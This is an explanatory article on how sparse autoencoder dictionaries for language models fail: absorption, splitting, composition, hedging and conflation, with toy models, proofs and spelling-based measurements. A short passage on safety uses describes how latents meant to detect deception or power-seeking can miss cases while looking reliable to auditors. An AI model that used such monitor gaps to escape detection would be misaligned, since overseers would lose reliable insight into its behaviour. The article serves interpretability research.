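# Absorption, splitting and other failures of sparse autoencoder dictionaries

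## What a sparse dictionary is and what it is used for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The list is called the dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept the model represents, so that a person can see which concepts are present as the model processes a text. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The literature on SAEs is already large, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies on language processing.

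The hope that each latent will match one concept holds only in part. A latent that seems to track a concept may fail to activate on some instances of it, and a single concept may be split across many latents or merged with another concept. These failures follow patterns, so researchers can test for them. They matter most when a claim about a model's safety depends on what a latent does or does not detect.

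### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still used in many experiments, the activation has 768 entries. Most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds its output to.

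A feature is a concept or property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength. As evidence, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the well-known result that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The assumption does not fit every feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes up two dimensions.

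A dictionary is needed because features don't each have their own neuron (one entry of the vector), and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these directions if it tolerates some interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others that are absent appear to be faintly present too.

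Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

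Shi and colleagues show why rarity helps with an example of three features in a plane, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength t, reading along its own direction gives t, and reading along each of the others gives −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, and the recovery is exact. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if no feature were present. Superposition works as long as such coincidences are rare, and an SAE relies on the same rarity to undo it.

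### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and decides which latents fire and how strongly. The decoder holds one direction for each latent and adds up the directions of those that fired:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here f is the list of latent values, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b, and σ is a function such as the ReLU that leaves most latents at exactly zero. A latent fires, or is active, when its value is above zero. The width of the dictionary is the number of latents, normally several times the number of dimensions of x, because superposition implies that there are more features than dimensions.

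Training lowers a loss with two main terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of latents, where S(f) grows with the number or size of the active ones and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some designs add a small third term to revive latents that have stopped firing. The loss has no term for meaning and nobody labels the concepts, so any meaning a latent has is a by-product of reconstructing activations while keeping the penalty low.

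Take a toy model whose activations have two entries, and a dictionary of three latents with these directions, all of length one:

- latent 1, "French text": (1, 0)
- latent 2, "legal language": (0.6, 0.8)
- latent 3, "program code": (−0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and the offsets are zero. Let French be the only feature present in the text, with strength 2, so that x = (2, 0). The encoder multiplies x by each direction and gets 2, 1.2 and −1.2. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, which leaves f = (2, 1.2, 0). Latent 2 fires even though the text contains no legal language, only because its direction overlaps with latent 1's. The decoder then returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.72, 0.96), and the squared error is 0.72² + 0.96² = 1.44. If S(f) is the sum of the latent values and λ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.32, for a total loss of 1.76.

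Training could set latent 2 to zero by lowering every encoder offset to −1.2. The latent values become (0.8, 0, 0), which removes the false activation, but the reconstruction is now (0.8, 0), which is far too weak and has the same error of 1.44. If a threshold is used instead, so that values below 1.5 count as zero and the rest pass through unchanged, then f = (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is perfect. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses this contrast to explain why newer SAEs separate deciding whether a latent is active from estimating how strong it is.

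Unlike the encoder in the toy example, a real encoder can read a latent along a different direction from the one the decoder writes back. This lets training reduce interference, but it also means that a latent's decoder direction can match a concept well while the encoder fails to activate the latent in some cases where the concept is present, as happens in absorption.

### How training keeps the code sparse

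The original method is the L1 penalty, in which S(f) is the sum of the latent values, as in the example. It is easy to train with, but it increases with how strongly a latent fires as well as with whether it fires, so it pulls every value towards zero. Trainers also have to hold the decoder directions at length one, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

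TopK drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values for each activation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models as large as GPT-4. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the n × k largest values among n activations, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. In the experiments in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), the number of latents used ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others.

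JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold, like the 1.5 above, and penalises the number of active latents directly. That number changes in jumps, so it has no usable slope for training, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an estimate of the slope instead. The trainer can control the final sparsity only by trying different values of λ, whereas with TopK and BatchTopK the trainer sets it directly.

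The L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one input. A lower L0 means a sparser code and usually a worse reconstruction at the same width. In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) report that earlier work had found an L0 of 20 to 200 most interpretable. They trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents; the largest that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million.

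For years, researchers compared most new designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0. Both papers point out that a good score guarantees little. An infinitely wide dictionary could devote one latent to every possible activation, and it would then reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 without explaining anything.

### Comparing a latent with a concept

Karvonen and colleagues want an ideal SAE to provide a set of interpretable units that combine independently and faithfully represent the network's internal state. In the simplest version, each concept has one latent. Many papers call the latents "features", as if this were already so. Using "feature" for something in the model and "latent" for something in the dictionary leaves open whether the two match, which has to be tested.

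The test needs a concept with known answers, and it measures how well a latent detects that concept by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the latent fires. If 100 tokens in a sample begin with S, and a latent fires on 80 tokens, 76 of which begin with S, its precision is 76/80, or 0.95, and its recall is 76/100, or 0.76. The F1 score combines the two into one figure, here about 0.84. The distinction matters because people usually interpret a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, which gives some idea of its precision but none of its recall.

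Spelling is a convenient test case because the correct answer is always known. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for first-letter latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's small open Gemma 2 models. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in dictionaries with a high L0.

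That study compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a property in the model's activations. The probe shows how much of the property a linear readout can recover, and no SAE matched it. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that takes only k latents as input. To choose them, Chanin and colleagues first train a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that favours small weights, and keep the k latents with the largest weights. They then train a second probe on those k alone. The probe with k = 1 shows how well a single latent can stand in for the concept. A sharp improvement at k = 2 suggests that two latents share the concept.

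Probe results can also be misleading. A probe can succeed on a property that the model never uses, and Shi and colleagues note that many properties are linearly readable even in networks with random weights. Probes can also miss properties that are present. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two rare features are stored at opposite ends of a single dimension. The best linear readout captures only half of the variance of each feature, while a readout with a ReLU captures nearly all of it. Still, when a probe outperforms a latent, that is good evidence that the latent has missed something the activation contains.

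### Safety uses

The most direct use of a dictionary is detection. If a latent fires whenever a model represents deception, a monitor could watch that latent. Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Shi and colleagues, it described some of them as responding to deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and vulnerabilities in code. When someone has already named a concept and can label examples of it, a probe is the obvious alternative. A dictionary is particularly attractive because it may reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

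Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to the activation or fixing the latent's value while the model runs. In circuit tracing, researchers follow how some latents influence others on the way to an output, to explain how the model computed it. Researchers also use dictionaries to audit models, for example by comparing a model's latents before and after further training to see what the training changed.

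All of these uses depend on the latent activating wherever its concept appears. Chanin and colleagues single out bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where users need to be confident that latents track the behaviour fully. A deception latent with high precision but incomplete recall would look convincing in the examples an auditor inspected, yet fail to activate on some cases of deception. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude more generally that an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent.

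### Names for the failures

Several of the failures involve a hierarchy of features, in which a child feature is present only when its parent is. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes absorption, splitting and composition as distortions that optimizing for sparsity encourages. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) introduces hedging and attributes it to the reconstruction term and to dictionaries with too few latents.

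The vocabulary is not settled. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for the case where fruit, apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared direction. "Conflation" is a better name for that case because the special cases have no separate latent, whereas in the spelling example the "short" latent exists and fires.

| Failure | What happens | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
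| Absorption | A general latent is silent where a specific one fires | The "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short" | Chanin and colleagues, *A is for Absorption* |
| Splitting | One concept is spread over several narrower latents | "Punctuation mark" becomes separate latents for commas, periods and question marks | Bussmann and colleagues, on Matryoshka SAEs |
| Composition | Independent concepts merge into one latent | "Red" and "triangle" become "red triangle" | Bussmann and colleagues, on Matryoshka SAEs |
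| Hedging | A latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own | The only latent in a toy dictionary learns the parent feature plus a smaller share of its child | Chanin and colleagues, *Feature Hedging* |
| Dead latents | Latents stop firing over a long stretch of data | Only 12 million of 34 million latents in one dictionary were still alive | Gao and colleagues |
| Conflation | A general concept and its special cases share one direction | Fruit, apple, banana and pear cannot be told apart | Zhang and colleagues |

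## How a general latent comes to miss specific cases

Training can produce a latent for "starts with S" that doesn't fire on the word "short", because such gaps lower the loss. On "short", both the parent feature ("starts with S") and the child feature ("short") are present, so a dictionary with one latent per feature has to use two latents. If the direction of the "short" latent already includes "starts with S", one latent gives an equally good reconstruction with a sparser code.

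### The four-feature toy model

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this in *A is for Absorption* with artificial activations, whose true features they chose. The features were four orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. Each activation was the sum of the vectors for the features present. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations. This task is very easy, since there is no superposition and the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features.

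When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. Each latent's encoder detected one feature, and its decoder vector pointed in that feature's direction.

The researchers then changed one thing. Feature 1 still occurred in 5% of inputs, but only in inputs that also contained feature 0, which made feature 0 the parent and feature 1 the child. The SAE now learned this:

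| Latent | When the encoder makes it fire | Direction in the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | Parent present, child absent | Parent |
| Child latent | Child present | Parent + child |
| The other two latents | Own feature present | Own feature |

The parent latent's direction still matches the parent feature exactly, but the latent does not activate when the child feature is present. The autoencoder recovers the two independent features as cleanly as before.

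Nesting matters because it lets a latent for the child (feature 1) also write the parent's direction (feature 0) without error. In the independent run, features 0 and 1 occurred together in about 1.25 of every 100 inputs, and feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in about 3.75. A latent that fired on feature 1 and wrote both directions would have added feature 0 wrongly three times out of four. That error disappears when the child never occurs without the parent. The gap appears in the general latent rather than the specific one because a parent latent that also wrote the child's direction would be wrong whenever the parent occurs alone, which is in four fifths of the inputs that contain the parent.

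Till (2024) had predicted much of this some months earlier in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. Till imagined three features, two of them common, and a dictionary of three latents. Training might use the third latent for the combination of the two common features, with negative encoder weights that silence the single-feature latents whenever both features occur. The rare third feature would then have no latent, so this would lower the training loss only if that feature was rare enough and the sparsity penalty heavy enough. Nested features don't require this sacrifice, because the combined latent replaces the child's own latent and every feature can still be reconstructed.

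### The cost over 100 inputs

In 100 inputs with the frequencies of the nested toy model, the parent occurs alone in 20, parent and child occur together in 5, and neither occurs in 75. Features 2 and 3 add the same amount to the loss with or without absorption, so this example omits them.

In a faithful dictionary, the parent latent fires on 25 inputs and the child latent on 5, for a total of 30 firings. With absorption, the parent fires on only 20 inputs while the child still fires on 5, so the total falls to 25.

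The L1 penalty falls by less than the number of firings does, because it also depends on how strongly each latent fires. On the 5 shared inputs, the child latent has to produce the sum of the parent and child directions, a vector of length √2. Since trainers hold decoder directions at length one, the latent has to fire at √2, or about 1.41. The total penalty is 20 + 5 × 1.41 = 27.1.

| | Faithful | Absorbed |
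|---|---|---|
| 20 inputs with the parent alone | Parent latent at 1 | Parent latent at 1 |
| 5 inputs with parent and child | Both latents at 1 | Child latent at 1.41 |
| Number of firings | 30 | 25 |
| L1 cost | 30 | 27.1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Recall of the parent latent | 100% | 80% |

Chanin and colleagues set the weight of the penalty, λ, to 0.00003, so absorption lowers the loss by less than a millionth per input. This small reduction still decides the outcome, because the reconstruction error is zero with or without absorption and no part of the loss increases with it. A smaller λ weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. By contrast, conflation merges a whole family of concepts into one direction, which makes the reconstruction worse, so it lowers the total loss only when λ is above a certain value. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for that value.

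The parent latent's precision stays at 100%, so its strongest examples would not reveal the inputs it misses. Its recall could fall well below 80%. If the parent had five such children that never overlapped, and each had its own latent, the children would cover all 25 of the parent's inputs. The parent latent would have nothing left to fire on, and only the five narrower latents would represent the concept, which is splitting.

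*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces both failures to a loss that treats each input separately and has no term comparing how the dictionary codes the same feature in different inputs. One latent can write the parent's direction in 20 inputs and another in 5, and the loss doesn't penalize the inconsistency. The paper's training objective adds such a comparison.

### The proof that absorption lowers the loss

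The example compares two extremes. In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity loss also falls at every step between them. Let p be the direction of the parent and c the direction of the child. The proof assumes that:

- p and c have length one and are at right angles
- each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present
- the child never occurs without the parent
- the encoder uses a ReLU and no offsets
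- the other latents handle the other features perfectly

A number δ, from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), then sets the weights of the two latents:

| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | p − δc | p |
| Child latent | c | c + δp |

If the parent occurs alone, the activation is p. The parent latent has the value 1, the child latent has the value 0, and the reconstruction is p. If both occur, the activation is p + c. The parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent the value 1, so the decoder returns

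$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, because the child latent supplies whatever the parent latent leaves out. The sum of the latent values is 1 when the parent occurs alone and 2 − δ when both occur. If r is the share of inputs with the parent alone and q the share with both, the average sparsity loss is

$$r + q\,(2-\delta)$$

This falls steadily as δ grows, at a rate of q. With the toy model's frequencies it goes from 0.30 per input to 0.25.

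The pressure towards absorption grows with q, the frequency of the child, so it is strongest for common special cases. A child must also be common enough to have its own latent before that latent can absorb anything. A general latent should therefore be more likely to miss common special cases than rare ones, which is perhaps the opposite of what an auditor would expect.

The proof takes one shortcut. The child's decoder direction, c + δp, has length √(1 + δ²), whereas trainers normally hold it at one. That's why the cost in the proof falls from 30 to 25 per 100 inputs rather than to 27.1. With directions of length one, the child latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²), and the cost of an input that contains both features is

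$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 with full absorption, so the conclusion still holds. Jin and colleagues prove this version for features of any strength, essentially by using the fact that the longest side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined. They assume that the reconstruction stays equally good, which is exactly true only if the parent and child always occur in the same proportion.

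A more important limit is that the proof covers only one family of weights. It shows that a faithful dictionary can always reduce its loss by moving along that family, but not that full absorption has a lower loss than every other possible dictionary, or that training has to end there. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) closes part of this gap. It leaves out the encoder and chooses the non-negative latent values that give the lowest loss, with an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length one. At any optimum of this problem, no latent fires only when another latent is firing.

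In a faithful dictionary, the child latent fires only when the parent latent does, so some small change to the dictionary will always improve the training objective. This argument doesn't apply to the absorbed pair, because each latent sometimes fires without the other. A more powerful encoder would not prevent absorption, because the objective rules out the faithful dictionary.

### An explanation without a sparsity penalty

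In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation of absorption. They study the reconstruction loss alone, for features so rare that they seldom occur together. Their example is the concept "dog", made up of four breeds. They prove that if some encoder can make one latent respond to all four breeds, another encoder can give Border Collies their own latent and leave the first latent responding only to the other three.

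They connect such patterns with partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss. Training can get stuck there even though a better solution exists.

If Tang and colleagues are right, an absorbed dictionary is a poor solution where training got stuck, and better optimization should help. If the sparsity penalty causes absorption, the absorbed dictionary has the lower loss, and better optimization would only reach it more reliably. Results from the toy model support the penalty explanation. The same SAE with the same settings recovered all four features until the researchers nested two of them, which suggests that training was not just getting stuck. Tang and colleagues also prove only that absorbed patterns are possible, not that training often ends in them. Both causes could still contribute to absorption in a dictionary trained on a real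 model, where optimization is far harder.

### Why TopK has the same incentive

TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing them, so the saving in the 100-input example doesn't appear in their loss. On an input with both parent and child features, a faithful dictionary uses two of the allowed active latents, while an absorbed one uses only one. Jin and colleagues point out that the spare one can represent another feature, which lowers the reconstruction error.

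Chanin and colleagues tested this with a BatchTopK SAE and 12 features at right angles to each other. The parent occurred in 40% of inputs and the child in 60% of those. The other ten features each occurred independently in 15% of inputs. The SAE could use two latents per input on average and learned a clear absorption pattern.

An average input contains 0.40 + 0.24 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14 features. A faithful dictionary would need a latent for each, but the limit is 2, so it would have to leave some features out of the reconstruction. With absorption, parent and child together never need more than one latent, and the average drops to 1.90, which is within the limit. If the limit were three, both dictionaries could reconstruct everything and the loss would not favour either. Dictionaries for language models always leave some reconstruction error, though, so they can always use a latent freed by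 absorption to reduce it.

JumpReLU SAEs penalize the number of active latents, which drops from 30 to 25 only when the parent latent completely stops firing on the shared inputs. The L1 penalty falls gradually. At δ = 0.5, it is already down to 28.1 for the 100 inputs, but the count is still 30 because both latents still fire on the shared inputs.

### Varying strengths and imperfect nesting

In the basic toy model, every feature has strength 1 whenever it occurs. Real features vary in strength, and this makes absorption less tidy. A child latent that has absorbed its parent writes the two directions in a fixed proportion, so it can't reproduce an input in which the parent is unusually strong or weak. Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent vary and got these values:

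| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. The numbers are consistent if the child latent's direction has length one. To reproduce a child feature of strength 1 while firing at 1.27, the direction needs a child component of about 0.79, which leaves a parent component of about 0.62. Each time the child latent fires, it adds about 1.27 × 0.62 = 0.78 of the parent feature. If the parent feature's true strength is 1.00, the parent latent supplies the missing 0.22. If the true strength is 0.90, it supplies 0.12. If the true strength is 0.75, the child latent adds slightly too much, and the parent latent doesn't fire because it can't take a negative value to correct the excess.

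The code in the second row has an L1 norm of 0.22 + 1.27 = 1.49, compared with 2 for a faithful code, so partial absorption still reduces the L1 penalty. It is also easy to overlook, because a test that counts any value above zero as a firing would credit the parent latent with detecting the parent in the second and third rows. A monitor that raised an alarm at 0.5 would miss the parent in both rows.

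Absorption can also happen when the nesting is imperfect. In another run, the parent was present in 95% of the child's occurrences. When both features were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00, and the child latent fired at 1.05. When the child occurred alone, its latent fired at 0.95 and, by the same calculation as above, added about 0.29 of the parent to the reconstruction. This solution made the code sparser on 95% of the child's occurrences but caused an error on the other 5%. Here the reconstruction and sparsity terms of the loss do compete, so a heavier sparsity penalty should push the result further towards full absorption.

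This widens the problem considerably. Strict hierarchies such as spelling are fairly special, but many concepts nearly always occur with some broader one.

These results are less certain to hold when many features are active at once. All the toy models above have about two active features per input or fewer. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports experiments with a plain L1 SAE on nested features, about eight of them active at once, and the results differed from what the absorption literature would suggest. The paper does not resolve the disagreement, but it lists several possible reasons, including the density of the data, the lack of any method for reviving dead latents, and a strict criterion that counts a latent as matching a feature only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and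 0 when they are at right angles.)

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires the parent latent to have different encoder and decoder directions. Its decoder direction is the parent feature's direction, p, but its encoder direction must be p − c, where c is the child feature's direction, or the latent would fire when both features are present. A tied SAE can't do this because it uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, so its parent latent responds to the parent feature whether or not the child is present.

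In the four-feature toy model, tying the weights removed absorption completely. *Broken Latents*, a December 2024 follow-up post to *A is for Absorption*, tested whether tying also works in other settings. The first test gave SAEs eight latents for four independent features. An ordinary SAE learned one feature twice and used another latent for the combination of two features. The individual latents for those two features then stopped firing whenever the features occurred together. So even features that aren't nested can produce gaps when an SAE has more latents than it needs. A tied SAE learned the four features, and its other four latents died. It also recovered every feature when the researchers added a parent feature with two children.

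A tied SAE can still learn incorrect latents when it has too few of them. With five latents for 20 features, one correctly learned the five features that contributed most to the reconstruction error. The researchers then made two of those five the children of a feature that had no latent. Each child's latent now included part of the parent's direction and a negative amount of the other child's direction. This is closer to hedging than to absorption, because the parent has no latent that could fail to fire.

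A dictionary for a language model is almost certainly in this second situation, with more features than latents. The same researchers trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and still found absorption, or something like it, so tied weights have eliminated absorption only in toy models. Tied weights also have a drawback, because an SAE without a separate encoder can reduce interference only by moving its directions closer to right angles, whether or not the model's own features are arranged that way.

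### The mismatch that absorption leaves behind

In an ordinary SAE, absorption is visible in the weights because a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. With full absorption, the parent latent has encoder direction p − c and decoder direction p, while the child latent has encoder direction c and decoder direction p + c. Both pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 1 for the latents of the toy model's two independent features. If the parent latent failed to fire on three child features instead of one, its encoder direction would be p minus all three child directions, and the similarity would drop to 0.5. In hedging, by contrast, Chanin and colleagues found that the encoder and decoder change in roughly the same way and stay aligned.

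The parent latent is still suitable for steering, because its decoder direction is the true parent direction, but as a detector it misses inputs that contain the child. The child latent is a perfect detector of the child, but steering with it also adds the parent, and setting it to zero removes both. Comparing the dictionary's decoder directions with a known concept direction would show a perfect match for the parent latent and would not reveal the inputs it misses.

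Chanin and colleagues suggest that searching for latents whose encoder and decoder directions disagree might be a way to find absorption, but they warn that other things can also cause a disagreement. Measurements on real dictionaries support this warning. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compared the two directions for each latent in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and found an average similarity of about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The average was well below the Gemma values in a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia-160m, a much smaller model, Zhang and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.94 among the latents they examined in one layer.

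An average encoder-decoder similarity of 0.8 can't mean that most latents have absorbed something, or been absorbed, as strongly as in the toy model. An encoder direction also differs from its decoder direction because this reduces false activations from overlapping features. The toy model has no such overlap, since all its features are at right angles. A low similarity is a reason to test a latent on labelled examples, where a missing special case shows up as a loss of recall.

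## Measuring absorption in a trained dictionary

Low recall alone doesn't prove absorption. A latent can also miss an example because the model barely represents the concept there, or because the dictionary has no latent for the concept. A test for absorption has to find examples where the activation represents the concept but the general latent is inactive, and show that another latent supplies the missing direction. The two standard tests both do this with the first letters of words, but they identify the other latent differently.

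### The ablation test

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a spelling task. The prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter the model has to supply. Every word is a single token of English letters. The researchers recorded the activation at the new word and tested each dictionary in six steps:

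1. Train a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, and keep the other 20% for testing.
2. Use k-sparse probes to find the main latents for the letter. The best single latent always counts, and a further one joins it if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This way, a concept that has merely split in two (capital L and small l, for example) doesn't look like a failure.
3. Collect the test words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200, take a random 200.
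4. For each of these words, estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would harm the model's answer. This is an ablation. The harm is the drop in the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other 25.
5. Count the word as absorbed if the most harmful ablation exceeds the runner-up by at least 1.0, and the latent responsible has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
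6. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classified correctly.

Because of the last step, the absorption rate is usually much lower than the share of words the main latent misses. Suppose the probe is right on 1,000 words, the main latent misses 200 of them, and 50 of those pass step 5. Then the recall is 80% and the absorption rate is 5%. The test doesn't explain the other 150 misses.

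### The word "short"

The best-known case comes from the layer 3 Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 detects "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81. In a prompt containing several S words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired there instead.

Latent 1085 doesn't look like a spelling latent, because its cosine similarity with the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Its similarity is far below the 0.71 of the toy model's absorbing latent, presumably because a latent for a real word also has to represent the word's meaning and much else. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues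 found had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15.

Setting latent 1085 to zero had an effect of more than 6 on the model's answer, while the effects of all other latents were well below 0.5. The model might still have been computing the letter from another part of the latent's direction, such as the part that identifies the word, so the researchers removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and ablated only what remained. The effect disappeared, which showed that the model had been using the component along the probe direction.

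### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the absorption rate rose with width and fell as L0 increased. The rate varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. They also found absorption in L1 dictionaries they trained on the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and in TopK dictionaries they trained on Llama. So absorption isn't peculiar to Gemma or to JumpReLU, although they tested far fewer dictionaries of other kinds.

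Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give more exact figures for 36 of the SAEBench dictionaries, all for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used 168,964 tokens and replaced the ablation with a simpler condition: another latent has to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. These are five of the dictionaries:

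| Dictionary | L0 | Share of tokens absorbed | Precision of the main letter latent | F1 of the main letter latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 4% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents | 187 | 12% | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The shares pool all tokens, so common letters count for more. When every letter has the same weight, the widest TopK dictionaries reach shares of 22% to 32% at an L0 of 20 to 40.

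At an L0 of 640 the dictionary shows no absorption, but it is useless for identifying letters. Its main latent for a letter fires on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters, so it rarely misses a token for its own letter. An absorption rate therefore means little without the latent's precision.

The rate can also be low because the dictionary has no letter latent. In the ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50, the best candidates fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent made up for the tokens they missed. *Tree SAE* (2026), which also uses the first-letter task, counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4.

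Even when a dictionary has a good latent for a letter, many of that latent's misses have a cause other than absorption. The latent for B tends to miss Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-". The probe classified 84 of these missed verbs correctly, but only one was a case of absorption. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute the rest to the model, which encodes the first letter of such words weakly. Across the 36 dictionaries, the absorption rate had almost no correlation with the plain miss rate (0.15). It had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of tokens that the main latent missed while another latent associated with the letter fired.

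### Many small gaps, and not always a true child

In the TopK dictionary with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, most of them for words or word stems. The 26 largest accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. Correcting for one missing word would therefore barely change the letter latent's recall.

Some absorbing latents are also less specific than "short". In the TopK dictionary with 4,000 latents, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens, and 486 of these misses were cases of absorption. One latent accounted for 306 of the 486. It fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on begin with S.

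The researchers conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. Part of their evidence is weak. They report that none of 7,067 absorbing latents fired mostly on tokens where its letter latent also fired, but an absorbing latent by definition fires where the letter latent doesn't. The stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens on which these latents fire don't begin with the letter. But the letter latents seem to track something closer to "S near the start", which would include "estanding". The absorbing latents' concepts may therefore be more nearly contained in the concepts the letter latents track than in the categories defined by spelling.

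### The SAEBench version

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test for SAEBench because manual inspection had turned up cases that the original missed. In some dictionaries, the main latent usually still fired weakly, or several latents shared the work of replacing it. Their version drops the ablation and measures how much each latent adds along the probe direction. If latent i has the value a and the decoder direction d, and p is the probe direction, its contribution is

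$$a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

Let M be the total contribution of the main latents, and A the total of all other latents with a positive contribution. The absorption score for a word is

$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

The score is zero if M accounts for all of the activation's component along p. The dictionary's score is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly.

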